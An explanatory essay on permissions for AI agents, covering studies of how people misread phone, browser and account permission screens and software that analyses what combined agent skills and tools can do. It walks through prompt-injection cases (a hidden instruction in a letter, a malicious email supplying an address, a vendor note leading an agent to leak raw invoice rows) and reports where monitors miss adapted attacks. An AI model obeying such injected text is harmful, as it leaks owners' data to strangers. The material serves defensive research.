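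The system has to control the button, because if it merely approved whichever request came right after a click, a malicious app could get its request in first and use a click meant for another app. Roesner and colleagues concluded from prototypes and an evaluation that the approach was a promising way to give apps only the access they need without interrupting people. Microsoft, where several of them worked, also applied for a patent, *User-driven access control*, which covers telltale gestures as well as buttons. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) presented a version for unmodified operating systems.

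### When the agent does the choosing

Some of this applies directly to agents. An owner who wants help with a form can attach the lease to the conversation instead of connecting the whole documents folder. The assistant then gets one document, and the owner knows which one. Choosing a recipient from the address book could similarly let the assistant write to that person and nobody else.

It works less well when the owner wants the assistant to do the choosing. Someone who types "find the boiler guarantee" may not know which file it is, or whether it is a file or an email. The assistant has to work out what the words refer to, so it needs access to every place where the guarantee might be. The "cp" command has the same problem. Plain language is the most convenient way to direct an agent, but a plain-language request names a thing without granting the right to use it.

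Larger errands are harder still, because nobody knows at the start what the assistant will need. "Get the boiler fixed" might involve the guarantee, three plumbers, the family calendar and a payment. The owner could allow everything in advance, as the four standing permissions do, or answer a question at each step.

Some researchers have tried to predict the answers. In their 2026 survey of agent permission designs, Michael and Roesner found five that predict permissions from the context, usually including the user's request, and another that predicts them from the user's past decisions. A different design, MiniScope, uses a mathematical optimizer to find the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. These methods can keep permissions narrow with little effort from the user. But they replace the user's own choice, which made the file picker easy to understand, with a prediction. A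 user who never chose a file has no particular reason to know that the assistant can open it.

The picker could instead come later in the errand. One part of the software, with no way to send anything out, could search the whole folder and show the owner three likely documents in a window that the system controls. The part that can send would then receive only the document the owner chose. This adds a click, but the owner has to at least glance at the three documents to select the guarantee, whereas they could press "Allow" without reading. The owner could still pick the wrong one, especially if a stranger had sent the family a file called "Boiler guarantee".

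### Narrow permissions still combine

Spera's theorem about safe sets applies to small permissions as much as to large ones, so an agent with several narrow permissions can still combine them harmfully. Miller acknowledged the problem in 2006 with the example of an email program. Even an email program with only the authorities it needed would have "a dangerous combination of authorities", and Miller considered it the worst case among the programs that ordinary people use regularly. An assistant that reads mail, opens documents and browses the web needs more authorities than an email program does.

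Narrow permissions reduce what a combination can do. Suppose the owner runs twenty errands in a month, and each requires sending one document to one person, such as the lease to the landlord or the guarantee to the plumber. If every permission lasts, by the end of the month the assistant can send any of the twenty documents to any of the twenty people. That makes 400 pairings, of which the owner intended only 20. If each permission ends with its errand, the assistant never has more than one pairing available. With a standing permission for the whole folder and any address, the number of pairings has no practical limit.

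Ending the permission isn't quite enough, because the assistant may still have the text of the lease in its conversation. Each errand would also need a new conversation, which would make the assistant somewhat less useful, since people like not having to explain everything again.

Even a single pairing of permissions can allow harm. Suppose the assistant may read one letter and reply only to the landlord. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the letter, the assistant might tell the landlord that the family is moving out. The capability determines who receives the message, but not what the message contains.

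Miller answers the email problem by dividing the program. A small startup component receives all the authority and gives every other component only its share, so that a borrowed mathematics library never gets the address book. This doesn't work inside a language model, where everything the model has read can influence everything it writes, so designers have to use more than one model to divide an agent. Miller found that older programs such as Excel couldn't be subdivided either, though outside software can confine them.

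CaMeL, a 2025 design, splits the work between two language models. One plans the steps from the owner's request without seeing the email, and the other reads the email but has no tools. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the lease to the address given in the landlord's latest email. The first model plans in advance to find the email, get the address, attach the lease and send it. The second model only fills in the address, so a malicious email can't add a step, such as also sending the passport scan.

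It can still supply the wrong address. The agent would then use the owner's permission to send the lease to an address a stranger chose, just as Tymshare's compiler used its license to write the debugging notes to BILL. Dividing the models therefore doesn't eliminate the confused deputy, so CaMeL also controls where data may go, based on where it came from. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) addresses the same gap with a design that keeps classified contents away from unauthorized destinations.

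Michael and Roesner see two drawbacks in CaMeL. Its security rules are part of the architecture, so they are the same for every user, and nobody has yet extended it to let users set their own. A family that wants its travel agent to have the passport scan and a family that never wants to share it would be subject to the same rules. FIDES, a similar design, started with the same restriction. Its successor, PRUDENTIA, asks users on every request whether to override the default rules, which brings back the prompts.

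The other drawback is that agents with separated privileges struggle to adapt while they work. If the owner says "do whatever this letter from the council asks", the planning model can't plan the steps without the letter's contents. The owner has deliberately let the letter's author decide what the assistant does, and the assistant's only evidence that the author is the council is the letter itself.

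## What people understood of phone, browser and account permissions

An agent's owner still has to read some permission screens, however narrow the agent's permissions are. Phones, browsers and social networks showed people similar screens long before agents did, and researchers have been testing what users understand from them since at least 2009. A user can fail to look at the screen, misread a permission on it, or understand every permission and still not see what they allow together. There is plenty of evidence about the first two problems but little about the third, because nearly every study asked about permissions one at a time.

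### Install screens on early Android phones

In 2011, Android users installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested, and could either accept the whole list or cancel. Google did not review apps in advance and relied on the list to alert people to intrusive ones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this worked, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25.

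In the survey, only 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched laboratory participants install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions to them. After each participant had passed the permission screen, the researchers asked what had been on it. Four of 24 had looked at it. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the screen listed permissions, and the other ten had never noticed that it did. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

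Some users may have thought that somebody else was checking apps for them. In *A Conundrum of Permissions*, Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle, all of whom believed or hoped that Android screened apps before they reached the store. Participants described these imaginary reviews in some detail, including usability tests and patent checks. Liccardi, Pato and colleagues point out in *No technical understanding required* that people can also miss the permissions that matter in a long list.

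People who looked at the permission list often did not fully understand it. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, each person saw three permissions, drawn at random from eleven, and said what each one allowed. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. This result overstates their confusion, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Of all the answers, 53% included at least one right option, but only 21% were entirely right. The second figure was higher, but still only 30%, for people who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation.

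Many of the mistakes came from the headings, which were in larger type than the permissions. The permission "Directly call phone numbers" appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people who saw it, 35% said it let an app place calls, and 32% said it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

The researchers asked the laboratory participants to explain the permissions of an app on their own phone, expecting them to do better with an app they already knew. On average, participants explained 39% of the permissions correctly. In 29% of cases the explanation was too broad, nearly always because of the heading above the permission. One participant saw "Personal information" above the permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

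People could also understand one part of a permission and miss another. In interviews by Kelley and colleagues, most people knew that "read phone state and identity" let an app tell, for example, whether they were on a call. Most didn't realize that it also let the app read identifiers unique to the phone, which many advertising packages required. None of the 20 participants correctly explained all ten permissions they saw.

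### One question for a whole group of permissions

In 2015, Android began asking for permission while people used an app, as iPhones had done since 2012. To limit the number of requests, it asks about groups of related permissions. Users therefore see the same request to let an app "make and manage phone calls" whether the app needs the phone's unique ID or needs to place calls. Each group is a small combination of permissions that the phone's maker chose in advance and the user accepts as a whole with one tap.

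Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested what people think these permission groups contain. They recruited 180 Android users and 179 iPhone users through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw the permission requests for four randomly chosen groups and selected everything they thought the app could do after they tapped "Allow". The options included everything the group allowed, two things it didn't, "None of these" and "I don't know".

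Only 22 of the 359 people (6.1%) got all four permission groups exactly right. Another 28% chose no wrong answers but missed at least one right one, and the remaining 66% thought at least one group allowed something it didn't. Someone with an even chance of getting each group exactly right would get all four right about 6% of the time, so a low score on the whole test doesn't rule out a fair understanding of some groups. Among Android users, 80.5% of the answers about location were exactly right, compared with 10.3% for the phone group and 8.3% for contacts.

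The answers about the phone group show what people missed:

| What "make and manage phone calls" lets an Android app do | Share of respondents who selected it |
|---|---|
| Make a phone call | 79% |
| Answer a phone call | 66% |
| Know whether the phone is making a call | 62% |
| Get the phone number | 47% |
| Get the phone's unique ID | 24% |

People generally knew about the powers that the wording mentioned and missed the ones it left out, such as access to the phone's unique ID, which a company can use to track the owner. Among Android respondents, 90% knew that the contacts group let an app read their contacts, but only 24% knew that it also revealed the email address of their Google account.

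People also often overestimated what a permission allowed. On both kinds of phone, 37% thought that permission to use the camera let an app look through existing photos, which required a different permission. Felt and colleagues argue that overestimating an app's access undermines the warnings. People who believe that every app gets dangerous powers have little reason to read any particular list of permissions.

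Shen and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand larger permission groups more often. The Android results show a trend in that direction, but the correlation uses averages for only four group sizes and isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.114). Larger groups also had more correct options to select, so a perfect answer was harder to give however well people understood the wording.

Better wording may have helped in one case. Of the iPhone users asked about location, 83% understood that "Always allow" let an app read their location in the background. Only 17% of participants in a 2013 study knew that background apps could have the same access as the app on the screen. Between the two studies, Apple added a button for allowing access only while the app was in use, and seeing both buttons probably made the difference clear. But the studies asked different people different questions,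 and the public may also have learned about location tracking from the news.

People were also confused about who wrote the requests. On iPhones, part of each request is an explanation written by the app's developer, but 55% of the iPhone users didn't know this. Most of those thought the explanation came from the phone's own software. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) note in *The Power of Words* that developers can write these explanations as they choose. Agents have the same weakness, since whoever runs a Model Context Protocol server supplies the descriptions of its tools.

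Some users understand much less about permissions than the people in these online samples. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a study of predatory loan, gambling and trading apps, tested users with low literacy and found that 85% of them did not understand basic app permissions.

### What extra information changed

In a second survey, Shen and colleagues tested whether more information would change people's decisions. They showed 1,200 people requests from three fictional apps. A restaurant guide requested access to their contacts, a ride-sharing app to their calendar and a utility company's app to their location. People chose whether to allow each request, read one additional message and chose again. Each person saw only one type of message, in either a reassuring or a worrying version.

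One worrying message was that the app would access the data even when the user wasn't using the app. After reading it, 17% to 46% of those who had first allowed the request refused, depending on the app and the phone. People rated this the most helpful of the six kinds of information tested. Reassuring messages usually changed fewer minds, and in a few cases they backfired. Eight people who had allowed the utility company's app to use their location refused after reading that it would *not* misuse it in a particular way, perhaps because the message reminded them that it could.

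The survey measured whether people changed their decisions, so its results don't show that they understood the permissions better. A message that the app had a rating of 2.1 in the app store changed between 26% and 62% of decisions. A bad rating may be a good reason to refuse a permission, but it doesn't explain what the permission allows.

In five of six comparisons, three of them statistically significant, survey respondents who understood a permission group were less likely to allow the request than those who didn't. For the ride-sharing app's calendar request on iPhones, 56% of those who understood allowed it, against 66% of those who didn't. The gap is modest and may exist partly because cautious people take more trouble to learn about permissions. The results don't show which group chose better, because the apps were fictional and there was no right answer.

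### Judging an extension by its purpose

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking spelling. Of the 50 most downloaded extensions for Firefox, 47 request access to the user's data on all websites, including the passwords the user types.

Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, surveyed 353 people who used extensions. When asked about extensions in general, 54% thought an extension could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. When asked whether an ad blocker could read their passwords, about one in ten said yes, four in ten said no, and about half didn't know. Yet 85% of respondents used an ad blocker, and ad blockers typically have the same access as other extensions.

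People seem to infer what an extension *can* do from what it is *for*. They realize that a password manager can read their passwords, but it doesn't occur to them that an ad blocker can too, because it doesn't need passwords to block ads. The household assistant's owner could easily make the same mistake, because they think of it as something that pays bills and contacts plumbers, and neither task makes them think of the passport scan.

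Each participant then read the permission text from one of three browsers and answered the questions again. On a scale from −5 to 5, covering five things that the permissions allowed, the median score rose from 2 to 3. Some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between browsers is more reliable, because participants saw one of the three at random. People who saw Chrome's text, "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", averaged 2.6, while those who saw Safari's averaged 1.3.

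This is surprising because Safari's text was the most specific, warning that an extension could read passwords, phone numbers and credit cards. But four of the five scored questions were about changing or blocking something, such as replacing a page's advertisements, and Safari's text mentioned only reading. The vivid example of one danger may have led people to overlook the others, although the survey did not test this.

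### Whether people see what several permissions allow together

An early Android app with permission to read contacts and use the Internet could send the contacts to its maker, much as the household assistant can leak the passport scan. This combination was hard to avoid because 941 of 1,100 Android apps in a count cited by Kelley and colleagues requested full Internet access.

To foresee the leak, a user had to know what each permission allowed. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 60% of respondents knew that an app with the contacts permission could read their contacts, but only 41% knew that full Internet access let an app send information to its server. On these figures, at most about four in ten people could have worked out the leak from the labels. Felt and colleagues didn't test whether anyone actually worked it out.

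Felt and colleagues came closest to testing whether people understood a whole set of permissions with one question in their laboratory study. After going through all the permissions of an app on their own phone, participants said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose apps could send texts said the app couldn't, and eleven of the 21 whose apps couldn't send texts thought the app could.

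One of those eleven did reason about a combination, and thought the app could send a text by using its personal information, phone and network permissions together. This was wrong, because Android had a separate permission for sending texts and the app didn't have it. But to know that, users had to know which of Android's 134 permissions were *missing* from the list. A participant with some experience of programming for Android made much the same mistake. With an agent, this kind of reasoning might well be right, because an agent that has no tool for sending messages but can browse the web may be able to send one through a form on a website.

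Even a complete list of an app's permissions could mislead a careful reader. Felt and colleagues asked people what the camera permission allowed, intending the correct answer to be taking pictures. They then discovered that every Android app could view and change the photo library without any permission, so they also had to count seeing and deleting other apps' pictures as correct. Only 7 of 72 people selected all the correct answers.

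*I'm Allowing What?*, a Microsoft laboratory study by Tam, Reeder and Schechter, tested 17 ways of showing what a fictional Facebook app could do with a person's account. In 2009, 33 Facebook users looked at lists such as "see and change your photos, add to your notes" and answered questions about one item at a time. The instructions ruled out combinations by telling participants to assume that no action implied another, so permission to add photos did not include permission to see them.

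The study does show that people took in less of a list when it was more detailed or longer. They gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so guessing would average zero. When the list named only kinds of data, such as photos or contacts, people averaged 0.80 after seeing it for two seconds. When it also specified what the app could do with each, they averaged 0.49 even after eight seconds. Scores generally fell further as the list grew from three pairs of action and data to eleven.

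The visual design made little difference. People liked icons best and found items fastest with them, but they remembered no more than they did from paragraphs or tables. Grouping the list by action ("see: photos, notes, friends") helped more than grouping it by data. When people had only a few seconds, they averaged 0.55 with lists grouped by action and 0.39 with the other lists. These results concern finding and remembering what is on a list, which users have to do before they can work out what the permissions allow in combination.

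Shen and colleagues studied permission groups that were real combinations, but they asked what each group contained. Someone could correctly select both the phone number and the unique ID without realizing that an app with both could add the number to its record of that phone. Larger studies have also focused on individual requests. *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations and Attitudes* (Cao, 2020) followed 1,780 Android users in ten countries for 30 days and recorded which requests they granted and which they expected apps to make.

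Connecting an app to an online account is the closest earlier equivalent of connecting an agent to a mailbox. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines apps that can, for instance, use someone's calendar or send email for them. The researchers asked 432 people to recall the access they had given, then invited 214 of them back to look at the apps connected to their own accounts. The study covers memory and attitudes, and a person could remember every connected app without knowing what any of them could do with access to both mail and a calendar.

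People may also fail to foresee what someone could infer from their data. Kariryaa and colleagues cite research by Schneegass and colleagues in which non-experts did not connect access to a device's sensors with what someone could infer from the readings. This gap exists even with one kind of data, and combining several kinds widens it. For example, a flight confirmation email gives the dates a family will be away, and their lease gives their address. An assistant with access to both could tell a stranger when that house will be empty, although neither document contains that fact. None of these studies asked people to foresee an inference from two kinds of data at once.

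The claim that people miss what permissions allow in combination is therefore mostly an inference. It is reasonable, because people who don't know what each permission allows are unlikely to work out what the permissions allow together. But these studies don't show how many people would miss the danger if they understood each permission perfectly.

### From install lists to requests at the moment of use

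Asking for permissions while people use an app fixed some problems with the install screen. Users no longer had to accept everything or go without the app. They could also see what a request was for, since someone who has just tapped a button to take a photo can guess why the app needs the camera.

It is hard to say whether people also understood permissions better. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 21% of answers about install-time permissions were entirely right. Across the ten Android groups tested by Shen and colleagues, the average was about 38%. The two surveys used different questions and recruited people differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of improvement.

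After the change, Android still gave older apps all their permissions at installation so that they would keep working. Shen and colleagues examined the phones of 4,636 Android users in 2018 and found that 62% had at least one such app. When shown the notice for one of these apps, 38% of the Android users in the first survey wrongly expected the app to ask again later.

Despite its faults, the install screen let users see an app's permissions together. Requests at the moment of use arrive separately, and the full set is in the settings, where few people look. Of the 20 people Shen and colleagues interviewed, two checked their permission settings regularly and eight said they never would. When the researchers had them look, five quickly noticed an app with access they hadn't expected, and one asked why WhatsApp had their location.

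*Security Types for Usable Permissions Prompts* (Glascott, Gouni and Aldrich, 2025) proposes a way to recover some of that overview. Because a program's code is fixed, software can examine it before it runs and list every request it might make, including what data each request covers and where the data would go. Related requests can then share a prompt, so a video-calling app would ask for the camera and the microphone together. Requests for sensitive data stay separate so that people can decide on each one. A fitness app, for example, would still ask for location and movement data in two prompts. The researchers have not tested the design on users.

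An agent has no fixed program of this kind, because it chooses its tools as it works, partly in response to what it reads. Suppose a user types "get the boiler fixed", and ten minutes later the agent asks to open the documents folder. On a phone, the user's own tap would usually explain the request, but here the user didn't see the step that led to it. The same prompt could appear whether the plumber had asked for the number on the guarantee or a stranger's email had told the agent to look for a passport.

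The order of requests also matters. The owner risks little by letting the assistant send a message before it has opened anything, but once it has read the lease and the tax returns, the message could contain either. If the permission prompt describes only the latest step, the owner has to remember what the assistant has already read, including anything it read under a permission granted months ago.

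## How software works out the combined reach

Few owners will remember what their assistant read last month or work out which of its permissions are risky in combination. Software can help with both, but if its analysis misses a way for files to leak, the summary shown to the owner will miss it too, however clearly it is written.

William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel presented an early attempt, Kirin, for Android phones in 2009. When someone installed an app, Kirin compared the permissions it requested with nine rules, most of which described a combination of permissions. One rule covered apps that could detect phone calls, record sound and use the Internet, because they could eavesdrop on calls. The researchers tried the rules on 311 popular apps. They found five that they thought people should install only with extreme caution, and another five whose dangerous permissions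 were reasonable for what the apps did.

Kirin's input was reliable because Android enforced the permissions listed for each app. Software that analyzes an agent often has to rely on descriptions and code written by strangers. Kirin also looked at one app at a time, whereas an agent can combine everything its owner has connected to it.

### Checking add-ons before the agent uses them

Many agents accept skills, which are add-ons that anyone can publish. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, for a new task, such as filing expenses. The agent can use all its installed skills in the same session, so their abilities combine as permissions do.

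Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often skills that look safe separately become risky together. They followed the example of later Android research, including a tool that compared 13 million pairs of apps. Their own tool, SkillReact, scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. It looks for eight abilities:

- reading files
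- writing files
- contacting outside servers
- accepting connections from outside
- reading environment settings, where programs often keep passwords
- starting other programs
- using credentials
- reading information about the computer

The scanner searches each skill's instructions and code for a fixed list of patterns. For example, a web address in the code or the phrase "call an API" in the instructions counts as contacting outside servers.

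The researchers then listed ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. More than half of the skills (869) had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 counted as individually safe, which means only that they matched nothing on the list. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 / 2). For each pair, SkillReact merges the two lists of abilities and checks whether the result includes a forbidden combination. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

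A pair can match several combinations, so the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. The researchers audited 200 of them, 20 for each combination, to estimate how many were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rated every match, and a person reviewed both ratings and made the final decision. A match counted as real if the skills actually had the abilities and could plausibly cause the harm.

| Forbidden combination | Abilities it requires | Flagged pairs | Judged real, out of 20 |
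|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking files | Read files, contact servers | 33,708 | 2 |
| Leaking environment settings | Read settings, contact servers | 17,808 | 5 |
| Stealing credentials | Use credentials, contact servers | 13,568 | 5 |
| "Lethal trifecta" | Use credentials, read files, contact servers | 6,996 | 5 |
| Leaking details of the computer | Read computer information, contact servers | 2,968 | 3 |
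| Gaining extra privileges | Read settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Leaving a permanent back door | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Downloading and running a program | Contact servers, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Spreading to other systems | Use credentials, contact servers, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Letting an outsider run commands | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

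The researchers weighted each combination by how often it occurred and estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

Many of the false matches came from the scanner's crude reading of text. For example, it could label a skill as using credentials because the instructions said "no API keys needed". The researchers also compared the scanner's labels for 50 skills with a language model's, using a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.50 for contacting servers but only 0.03 for reading files. The most common match, leaking files, therefore relies on the file-reading label, where the scanner and the model agreed barely more than they would by chance.

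The auditor could see the two models' answers, which weakens the audit. The auditor upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed, so the auditor's own judgment affected only the other 41 of the 200 matches. An auditor who hadn't seen the ratings might have reached a different total.

The list of combinations also limits what SkillReact can find. It leaves untrusted content out of Willison's lethal trifecta, because that is a way of delivering an attack rather than an ability. Each three-ability combination on the list contains a forbidden pair, so the scanner can't detect a harm that appears only when three abilities are combined. The scanner also doesn't chain results. In terms of Spera's closure, it runs a single round, so it would miss an agent that can reset a shop password by email and then buy something.

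### What the figures mean for someone with ten add-ons

Suppose someone installs ten skills picked at random from the 651 that counted as safe. The ten skills make 45 pairs, and SkillReact would flag about ten of those pairs at a rate of 22.25%. To estimate how many pairs are really risky, the researchers multiply 22.25% by 18.2%, which gives 4.05%, or about two pairs out of 45. Someone who looked into all ten warnings would, on average, find eight false alarms.

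The multiplication assumes that if a pair matches several forbidden combinations, those matches are either all real or all false. If every real match belonged to a different pair, the share of risky pairs would be 6.78%, or about three pairs in the example. The true share could also be below 4.05%, because one risky pair may have several real matches.

People don't pick skills at random either, and their choices affect the number of flagged pairs. Three skills that only read files and seven that only contact servers would make 21 flagged pairs, while ten that only contact servers would make none. The estimate also assumes that the agent can use all its skills together without asking. Wang and colleagues note that isolating skills from one another, or limiting which servers they can contact, would reduce the danger.

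The researchers propose running the check, which takes less than a millisecond, whenever a user installs a skill. The software would block a skill that completes a combination they rate critical and give a warning for other combinations. They rate stealing credentials as critical, but 15 of the 20 matches they audited for it were false positives. On those figures, the check would block many harmless skills.

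This check reports a risky combination only if the installed skills didn't already allow it. Once an agent can read files and contact servers, adding another skill that contacts servers produces no new warning about leaking files, even if it adds a new way to leak them. A slower mode lists every risky pair and the text that led to each match, but this gives the user more to read.

Checks of this kind can also understate the danger. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested an analysis tool on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The tool missed the seven servers written in JavaScript when it analyzed their code, but detected all seven when it ran them in an isolated environment and monitored what they did.

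### Whether models act on a dangerous combination

An agent with a dangerous combination of abilities may never use it. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of skills that together let an agent download a program and run it. They gave Claude models the text of both skills in a pair and asked directly for the harmful action, nine times per model. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command eight times and refused once. Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times.

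The researchers then kept the request the same and changed the skills, using six models from other companies. The models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, so the dangerous pair wasn't what made them comply. But this control gave the models no tools, recorded only their written replies, and did not include the Claude models.

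Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's skills determine what it could do, but whether it does so depends on the model. But the request in their test already spelled out the whole attack, so the skills could make little difference. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested attacks in which one skill finds a target and another can act on it. No attacks succeeded with only the first skill, and an average of 1.4% succeeded with only the second. With both, more than 90% succeeded against an agent running DeepSeek-V4. Success rates were also high with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and lower with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

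The second test is closer to the household's problem, where the assistant may get an address from an email and something to send there from the documents folder. Models differed widely in both tests. A summary based only on permissions can therefore show what is possible but not how likely any of it is. The likelihood may also change when the agent's maker replaces the model, even though the owner's permissions stay the same.

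### Sorting tools by their consequences

Most people care whether an agent can spend their money or delete their files, and don't think in terms of environment settings or starting programs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that translates tools into the kind of consequences people care about.

The program, called a mapper, sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and input format. It then assigns three sorts of label:

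- what the tool does, such as read, delete, send or spend
- whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records
- whether it affects only the user's own environment, or also other people, money or the physical world

The program saves the labels and applies the user's standing rules each time the agent calls the tool. If two rules conflict, the program follows the stricter one. If the model's answer is invalid or marked low-confidence, the program asks the user for approval.

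To test the mapper, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people label 120 of them, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools. Yan used 20 to improve the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. The model gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of these 100 tools, and the right main action for 90.0%. Its labels matched theirs on sensitive data for 77.8% and on who or what the tool affects for 86.9%.

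The difference between 69% and 90% matters. Suppose a calendar tool changes an appointment and then emails everyone invited to it. The correct labels are "modify" and "send". If the model returned only "modify", it would have the main action right, but the emails would still go out even if the owner had said "never" to sending.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action to measure how often such errors would occur. The mapper missed 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts to 7%. The precaution helped only a little because just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence cutoff.

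The mapper's answers could also vary. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. Each clear tool got the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the difficult ones changed between runs. Two owners with the same tools and rules could therefore have different protection.

On the full set of 120 tools, the model matched the human action labels exactly for 72.5%. Of the simpler methods, searching for words such as "delete" matched for 43.3%, and inferring the actions from broad levels of access (read, write or administer), like those on an account authorization screen, matched for 16.7%. The comparison slightly favors the model because the set includes the 20 tools Yan used to improve the instructions.

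Yan's mapper labels each tool separately, so it doesn't work out the combined reach. Its labels could be used to do so, with "reads financial data" and "sends" together meaning that the agent can send someone the owner's bank records. But if the mapper missed each label 14% of the time, independently of the other, it would recognize both in only 74% of cases (0.86 × 0.86). It would miss the combination less often if the agent had several tools that can send, since it would need to label only one of them correctly, along with the tool that reads financial data.

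Even perfect labels would cover only what a tool can do in general. A message to the plumber and a message to a stranger would both be labelled "send", and a tool that operates a web browser might spend, send or delete depending on the page. A server's owner could also write a misleading description on purpose, and Yan did not test this. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

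### Following data while the agent works

Telling a harmless message from a harmful one often requires knowing where its contents came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

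Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of lineage, meaning which earlier data a file or message was made from. A recorder outside the agent notes every tool call, with its inputs and its effects, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. A second program turns this record into a graph of which items the agent derived from others, copied, or gave someone access to. When the agent writes a new item *z′* after reading the items *z₁* to *zₖ*, the program follows this rule:

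L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z₁*) ∪ L(*z₂*) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

L stands for an item's recorded ancestry. Under the rule, a new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. If the agent puts raw invoice rows into report.csv, then compresses and renames the file, the result still has the raw rows among its ancestors.

The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an item without copying anything from it. It also can't settle the invoice case by itself, because proper summary totals come from the raw rows too and so have the same ancestry. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file as well as which data it used.

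Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it, and compares this with the user's original restriction. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation:** the effect would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete and the monitor finds no violation.

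Keeping "unknown" separate stops the software from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. It also lets the software tell the user what it can't trace, such as where an attachment came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 actions that broke a restriction and 120 that didn't. It caught 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six, so its recall was 89.2% if the unknowns count as misses. On the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the action itself, such as those with a forbidden recipient, and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. The 120 violations were variants of 24 scripted attacks, so they are less varied than 120 separate attacks would be.

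The researchers also had the monitor automatically block both violations and unknowns. They ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 120 attacks each. The agents carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of the runs, respectively, without the monitor, and in six and seven with it. With the monitor, each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

The researchers removed parts of the monitor one at a time and repeated the tests with the Llama agent to find out which parts mattered. They also tested the monitor against attacks adapted to it, and with a recorder that captured only part of what happened.

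| Version of the monitor | Violations caught that depended on earlier steps, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 120 | Unauthorized actions carried out, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without links between items | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Complete, against adapted attacks | 60 | 5 | 12 |
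| Complete, with a partial record | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Memory of earlier steps mattered most, and the user's restriction mattered nearly as much. Removing the restriction tripled the false alarms, because the monitor could then react only to actions that looked sensitive in general. This is a problem for the household, because few restrictions are as clear as "summary totals only". An owner who types "get the boiler fixed" has not said what the assistant must not send.

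The partial record is the most realistic of these tests, because many outside services won't report everything they do. It lowered recall to 63.8%. It also caused blocking to disrupt more legitimate work, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Lineage is also harder to track when a language model writes the message, because a strictly cautious record would have to count everything in the conversation as an ancestor, so the tax returns would soon be among the ancestors of every message.

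### Comparing an action with earlier approvals

ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built for agents that use MCP tools, does not need the user to state a restriction. It compares each tool call with what the user has already approved. For every call, a language model fills in four items:

- the source, or where the data comes from
- the destination, or where it goes
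- whether the data is sensitive
- the effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

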